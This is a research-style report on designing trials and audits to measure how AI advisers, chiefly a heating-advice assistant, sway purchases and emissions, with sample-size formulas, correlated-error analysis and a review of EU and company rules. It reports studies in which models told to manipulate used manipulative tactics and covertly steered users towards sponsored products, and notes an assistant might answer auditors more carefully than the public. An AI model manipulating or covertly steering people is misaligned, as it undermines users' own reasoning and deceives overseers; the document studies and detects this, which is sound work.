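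In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% from the other version. Both versions changed people's policy beliefs and their willingness to sign a petition more than the cards did, but the two versions did not differ significantly. The number of manipulative replies was therefore a poor guide to how people responded. This doesn't show that manipulation is harmless, since it still undermines people's ability to reason for themselves.

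In the supplement task, the version told to manipulate was the most likely to make people switch their preferred product, but neither version significantly changed whether people gave up part of their bonus for a trial pack or asked to speak to a health adviser. A heating trial should therefore record both what people think of heat pumps and what they do about them.

The comparison group determines what a trial measures. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with cards that also argued mainly for one side, so they measured what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. The effect could be larger when compared with no information. A trial of heating advice would ideally have four groups. The figures below are invented.

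| Group | Chose a heat pump |
|---|---|
| No AI | 20% |
| Web search | 22% |
| Plain model | 26% |
| Model steered towards gas | 18% |

Compared with no AI, the steered model lowers the share by only 2 percentage points, which its operator could call negligible. Compared with the plain model, it lowers the share by 8 points, which is the effect of the operator's instructions. The 4-point gap between web search and the plain model measures how much more people gain from a conversation than from looking things up.

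Existing trials cover parts of this design. Remshard and colleagues compared chatbots with web search and with no help, but didn't include a model with a sponsor. Salvi and colleagues compared search, neutral chat and steered chat, but only for people choosing a book.

Participants can also guess what researchers want to hear, especially when a trial asks for their beliefs before and after the chatbot argues with them. Remshard and colleagues reduced this problem by letting participants start the conversation and not telling them a knowledge test would follow.

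Results may not transfer between countries. In the manipulation study, outcomes differed significantly in 22 of 24 comparisons between India and the UK or the US. A British trial of heating advice would be weak evidence about Indian households, even if their homes were similar.

### Monitoring real use

In field monitoring, a company offers most customers its system, withholds it from a randomly chosen group for a while, and compares the two groups' meter readings or purchases. The comparison has to include everyone offered the system, even those who never opened it, as in the Californian thermostat trial, where the predicted savings did not appear.

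A trial can end on the day people make a choice, but field monitoring takes longer. A household that chooses a heat pump in March may install it in June, and its effect on heating bills won't be clear until the following spring. Researchers also need both gas and electricity readings, because a heat pump cuts gas use and raises electricity use.

The group without the assistant is never completely free of AI. Its members can ask ChatGPT about boilers, and some will hear a neighbour repeat what the company's assistant recommended. Both make the groups more alike, so the comparison tends to understate how much AI advice matters in general. It can still measure the narrower effect of this particular assistant on what customers do. A company could limit contact between the two groups by introducing the assistant in some towns a year before others, but its estimate would be less precise because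 it would be comparing a few dozen towns instead of thousands of households.

Meter readings don't show why a household changed its behaviour. If customers with the assistant buy more gas boilers, the cause might be a biased model, a sponsor's instruction or good advice for draughty houses. An audit and a trial can help distinguish between these causes.

### From one choice to total emissions

The total effect of AI advice on emissions is

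total = people advised × change in probability of the choice × share who follow through × environmental difference per choice − rebound − the AI's own footprint

As an example with invented figures, suppose 10 million people who are about to replace their heating ask an AI system what to buy. The advice raises the probability that someone chooses a heat pump by 2 percentage points, so 200,000 more people choose one. A third of them, about 67,000, install one. If each heat pump saves 1.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, the total saving before deductions is 100,000 tonnes a year.

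The next table changes one factor at a time and holds the others constant. The two savings figures come from the hypothetical home described earlier, one with dirty electricity and one with clean.

| Factor | Low value | Total (tonnes a year) | High value | Total (tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People advised | 1 million | 10,000 | 30 million | 300,000 |
| Change in probability | 0.5 points | 25,000 | 10 points | 500,000 |
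| Follow-through | 10% | 30,000 | 67% | 200,000 |
| Saving per heat pump | 0.6 tonnes | 40,000 | 2.2 tonnes | 147,000 |

The total is 300 tonnes with all four low values and 4.4 million tonnes with all four high values. Any single figure for AI's effect on emissions therefore rests on several large assumptions. The total can also be negative, because advice that moves people 2 points towards gas would add 100,000 tonnes of emissions.

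Each factor is easy to misread. "People advised" should include only people with a decision to make. If the 10 million are ordinary users and one in 15 replaces a heating system that year, the total falls to about 6,700 tonnes. "Follow-through" should be the rate among people whose choice the AI changed, who may be less committed than people who already wanted a heat pump. If a trial measures actual installations, its result already includes follow-through, so multiplying by a third would count the same loss twice.

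Multiplying averages can also mislead. Suppose half the 10 million live in large homes, where a heat pump saves 2.5 tonnes, and half in small homes, where it saves 0.5. The average saving is still 1.5 tonnes. If the advice changes minds only in the small homes, by 4 points, the average change is still 2 points, but the total saving is about 33,000 tonnes instead of 100,000. Researchers can avoid this error by estimating the total separately for each type of home.

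Rebound comes off next. If new owners keep their homes warmer and use up 10% of the saving, the total falls by 10,000 tonnes.

The AI's own footprint is probably much smaller. Remshard and colleagues cite estimates of 0.42 watt-hours for a short GPT-4o query and 0.30 for a Google search. If each of the 10 million people sends 20 such GPT-4o queries, they use 84,000 kWh, which causes about 17 tonnes of emissions at 200 g per kWh. Ten extra heat pumps among them would save roughly that much within a year. Longer answers and newer models may use far more energy, and the estimate appears to leave out training the model and building the data centres, but even 100 times the emissions would be 1,700 tonnes. The footprint matters most when the advice changes nothing, because no saving offsets it.

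The saving also recurs every year that the heat pump runs. Over 15 years, a saving of 100,000 tonnes a year would add up to 1.5 million tonnes, but only if the households would otherwise have had gas boilers for all that time. A household that would have bought a heat pump two years later anyway contributes only two years' saving.

### Why small effects need large trials

A change of 2 percentage points is important in the total but difficult to detect. Suppose 20% of people choose a heat pump without AI advice and 22% choose one with it. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

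n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The figure 7.85 comes from two conventional standards. A trial should find a real effect of this size 80% of the time (its power), and it should report an effect that doesn't exist no more than 5% of the time.

| Share choosing a heat pump | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 20% to 22% | about 6,500 |
| 20% to 25% | about 1,090 |
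| 20% to 30% | about 290 |

Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of people, because the difference in the bottom line of the formula is squared.

With 290 people per group, a 2-percentage-point effect means about 58 people choose a heat pump in one group and 64 in the other. Chance alone often produces a gap of ten, so nobody could tell whether the six extra choices were due to chance. With 6,500 people per group, the expected gap is 130, while chance alone typically produces a gap of about 45.

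Small trials usually miss small effects and exaggerate those they detect. With 300 people per group, about as many as Remshard and colleagues had, a trial would detect a 2-percentage-point change in purchases only around 9% of the time. To count as statistically significant, the measured difference would have to be at least about 6.5 points, more than three times the true effect. If journals and companies publish mainly significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated effects from small trials.

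Effects are also harder to detect in field monitoring because many of the people monitored never use the AI system. If an assistant changes its users' choices by 2 percentage points but only a quarter of customers open it, the average change is half a point, and the company needs about 100,000 people per group to detect it. Recruiting people who don't need new heating causes a similar problem. If one household in 15 replaces its heating during the study, detecting a 2-point change among those that do takes about 120,000 households per group. University researchers can rarely afford this, so they should recruit people whose boilers are failing. A company with millions of users could run the larger comparison quite easily.

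### When everyone asks the same model

A widely used model can make the same mistake for many people at once. Suppose 10,000 households need to know what size of heat pump to buy, and a typical estimate is 2 kilowatts (kW) too high or too low. If a different adviser works independently for each household, most of the errors cancel out, and the average estimate is off by only about 0.02 kW.

If all the households ask one model, their errors share a cause. For example, the model may have learned from text that assumes less insulation than most of these homes have. Statisticians describe this as a correlation, ρ (rho), between the errors of any two households. The typical error in the average is then

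σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

where σ is the typical error for one household and n is the number of households. With σ = 2 kW, ρ = 0.25 and 10,000 households, it is about 1 kW. Across all the homes, that comes to 10 megawatts of heating capacity that nobody needed, or that people needed and didn't get, compared with 0.2 megawatts for independent advisers. Adding more households barely helps, because ρ doesn't shrink as n grows.

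The typical error is 2 kW in both cases, so the individual householder faces no larger error. The harm falls on people who rely on errors averaging out, such as manufacturers deciding what to stock or network companies planning for winter demand. Householders also lose a useful check, because a neighbour's second opinion is worth little if the neighbour asked the same chatbot.

Shopping agents show how this could affect a market. In tests by Allouah and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit model 45% of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25% of the time. Some stapler brands received no sales. If most buyers delegated the choice to one model, a good product could almost disappear from the market. An update to the model could then suddenly restore the product's sales, since market shares shifted substantially between the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash and its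 official release.

Human advisers share errors too. Gas engineers take similar courses and have similar commercial reasons to recommend gas, so the comparison should be between two nonzero values of ρ, one for engineers and one for AI. A shared model has the advantage that its developer can correct everyone's advice with one update, which nobody can do for thousands of engineers.

Correlated errors also limit what a trial can prove. When 6,500 people talk to one model, researchers learn a lot about that model but can't tell whether the results apply to other models. Salvi and colleagues addressed this by randomly assigning people to five different LLMs.

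### Finding steering that users can't see

Few readers in the bookshop experiment noticed concealed persuasion, so asking users whether an assistant is biased is a poor test. Salvi and colleagues could detect the persuasion because the sponsored books were chosen at random, which let them work out how many of those books an unbiased assistant would sell.

An auditor who has the operator's cooperation can use the same method for heating. In each test conversation, the auditor randomly chooses which manufacturer the assistant's instructions name as the sponsor and leaves everything else unchanged. If a boiler moves up the list whenever its maker is the sponsor, the sponsorship caused it. The auditor should also compare how the assistant describes each option, because a sponsored boiler can gain customers without moving up the list if the assistant adds warnings about the heat pump ranked above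 it.

Even if the operator doesn't cooperate, an auditor can put the same requests to the public assistant and to the underlying model without the operator's instructions. If the answers differ, the operator has changed something, though it may have had a good reason. For example, an energy supplier might tell its assistant to leave out systems that the supplier can't install locally.

The effects of model updates can also look like steering, so the auditor needs a second assistant that runs on the same model but has no deal with the sponsor. The figures below are invented.

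| Gas boiler recommended first | Before the deal | After the deal | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant with the sponsor | 40% | 58% | +18 points |
| Assistant without the sponsor | 41% | 49% | +8 points |

The developer updated the model in the same month, which presumably explains the 8-point rise in both assistants. The first assistant's additional 10-point rise is the best estimate of the sponsor's effect. It could have another cause, such as a change to that assistant's product database, so the auditor should repeat the comparison when the deal ends.

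Any audit that uses invented customers will miss some steering. A sponsor might pay only for conversations with people who have recently searched for a boiler, or the assistant might push a product only after learning the householder's income. An operator could also recognise the auditor's repetitive questions and answer them more carefully than it answers the public.

Salvi and colleagues note that auditing is difficult without access to a system's objectives, constraints and logs. For a heating assistant, useful access would include the instructions in force on each date, the ranking rule, payments from manufacturers, and a random sample of real conversations with names removed. The auditor could then check whether similar households got different advice when a sponsor was paying. Privacy is a good reason to keep these records in a secure room, but it doesn't justify withholding the instructions,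 which contain no customer data.

### What the rules and company frameworks cover

The EU's AI Act bans some manipulation. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, harmful manipulation and exploiting people's vulnerabilities come first in Article 5, the law's list of prohibited practices. The explanatory text, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers techniques that people are not consciously aware of, or can't resist even when they are. A covert sales assistant fits this description quite well. But Akbulut and colleagues point out that Article 5 applies only when the practice causes or is likely to cause "significant harm".

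Ordinary environmental advice will rarely meet that condition. A chatbot that favours gas boilers because of its training text is biased, but it isn't using a manipulative technique. Hidden sponsorship that moves someone from one suitable boiler to another is manipulative, but it causes that person little harm. The ban would more plausibly apply if an assistant secretly pushed poor pensioners into heating systems they can't afford to run. A regulator might also try adding up the emissions from millions of small nudges, though it isn't clear that the law allows this.

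The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that signatories must assess, alongside weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and cyberattacks. It defines harmful manipulation as deliberately distorting what people believe or do, across a large population or among those who make high-stakes decisions. Its examples of what a risk might threaten include the environment.

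The chapter applies only to the most advanced models, and its chairs expected it to cover about 5 to 15 companies. It covers models, not the products other firms build with them, so an energy supplier's heating assistant would fall outside it, although the model's developer should take foreseeable uses into account. A covert campaign to change what ministers or millions of voters think about a carbon tax would come much closer to meeting the definition than a biased answer about boilers would.

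The chapter sets good standards for the risks it covers, requiring evaluations to be valid, reproducible and matched to how people are expected to use the model. But companies are still working out what a realistic manipulation test looks like. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that the signatories' taskforce discussed how to define realistic manipulation scenarios, including ones with chatbots, at its third meeting.

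Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes contexts, where additional harm "at severe scale" could reasonably be expected. A heating assistant that sold too many gas boilers would fall well below this threshold. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says the research behind it is at an early stage. Google DeepMind (2026) presents the 10,101-person study as part of the same effort.

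In April 2025, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) moved persuasion out of the company's main framework for severe risks. OpenAI said it would instead handle persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* listed harmful manipulation among the risks the company assesses. OpenAI (2026) explains that this document shows how its practices fit legal requirements, including California's law on advanced AI and the EU code. The Preparedness Framework remains the basis for managing the most serious risks, but Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting it.

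The Model Spec is probably the most relevant of these documents to everyday advice, because it applies even without severe harm. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi lists honesty and transparency, and supporting people in making their own decisions, among the Spec's five values. But a company's statement of values doesn't give outside auditors the right to check whether the company follows them. The limits on lobbying could also apply to someone who used ChatGPT to write thousands of emails to an air quality board.

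Ordinary environmental advice therefore falls largely outside these rules and frameworks. Consumer law may still cover a false claim about a boiler, but Salvi and colleagues found that models could steer people without saying much that was false. Kunkel and colleagues want the AI Act and the EU's law on online platforms to treat AI's environmental risks as systemic. This would draw more attention to the total effect, but it would be very hard to prove that one heating assistant poses a systemic risk. A duty to disclose sponsors and open the logs to independent auditors would be a more practical start, since nobody would have to prove severe harm first.

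### A test for one heating assistant

In an invented example, a British energy supplier's AI assistant advises homeowners on new heating. The supplier sells both gas boilers and heat pumps, and one boiler manufacturer pays it a commission. An independent team wants to know whether the assistant steers people in a harmful way.

The team recruits 6,000 homeowners whose gas boilers have failed or who plan to replace them within three months. Before anyone gets advice, each homeowner ranks their aims, such as a low purchase price, low bills over 15 years, quick installation or low emissions. A heating engineer then visits the home and lists the systems that would suit both the building and those aims. The engineers don't know which group anyone will join. These visits would be the most expensive part of the study, but without them the team couldn't tell whether a homeowner whose choice changed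 after getting advice had made a bad choice.

The team randomly divides the homeowners into four equal groups.

| Group | What people receive |
|---|---|
| No AI | Nothing beyond the advice they would normally seek |
| Web search | A search session without AI summaries |
| Plain model | The assistant's underlying model, without the supplier's instructions |
| Assistant | The product exactly as the supplier runs it |

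Each group has 1,500 people, which leaves over 1,100 if a quarter drop out. That is enough to detect a 5-percentage-point change from 20%. The team can't stop people from asking other chatbots, so it records whether they do.

Giving a deliberately harmful adviser to someone spending thousands of pounds would be unethical, so the team tests a secretly steered version separately, in a simulated purchase. In this smaller trial, 300 people use the steered version and another 300 use the plain model. The team excludes anyone who is about to buy heating and explains the deception immediately afterwards. The trial checks whether the team's measures can detect steering that the team itself created. If they can't, finding no steering in the real assistant means little.

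The main outcome is what people have installed after six months, confirmed by the invoice. The team also records whether the commission-paying manufacturer made it, whether it was on the engineer's list, what it cost and whether the homeowner regrets the purchase. The team then reads the gas and electricity meters for a year after installation and asks whether the home is warm enough. The study would take about 18 months.

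The meters will capture rebound in the home, such as warmer rooms, but the effect of steering on emissions may be too small to detect directly. If 5% of households buy a boiler instead of a heat pump, average emissions rise by 75 kg a year. If emissions typically differ by a tonne between homes, the margin of error with 1,100 homes in each group is about 84 kg, which is larger than the rise. The team would get a better estimate by multiplying the change in installations by the saving it measures in homes that switched.

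Before the trial starts, the team publishes the result that would count as harmful steering. Compared with the plain model, the assistant would have to do both of the following:

- raise the share of homes that install a product from the commission-paying manufacturer by at least 5 points
- raise the share that end up with a system the engineer had not listed as suitable.

Both increases would have to be statistically significant. The comparison is with the plain model because those two groups differ only in the supplier's instructions and product data. If 10% of people with the plain model end up with an unsuitable system, the trial is large enough to detect a rise to 15%.

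| Commission-paying products | Unsuitable systems | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Up by 5 points or more | Up | Harmful steering |
| Up by 5 points or more | No clear change | Steering that the supplier should disclose |
| No clear change | Up | Bad advice, but no sign of steering |

The same standard would apply if a heat pump manufacturer paid the commission. Pushing heat pumps into homes that can't use them well would count as harmful steering, however good the manufacturer's environmental aims were. Steering people from a suitable heat pump to a suitable gas boiler would fall in the middle row of the table, but it also adds emissions that harm other people. The team should report those emissions separately, because the homeowner's aims don't account for them.

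An inconclusive result would not exonerate the supplier. With 1,100 people left in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 3.3 points. An estimated rise of 1 point in commission-paying products would rule out a 5-point effect. A rise of 3 points would not, so the team would need more people or a longer study.

The supplier will probably also update the assistant during those 18 months. The team should record each version and repeat a short output audit after every update, with the sponsor's name swapped at random. If an audit shows a sudden change in the advice, the team should analyse homeowners who used the old version separately from those who used the new one.
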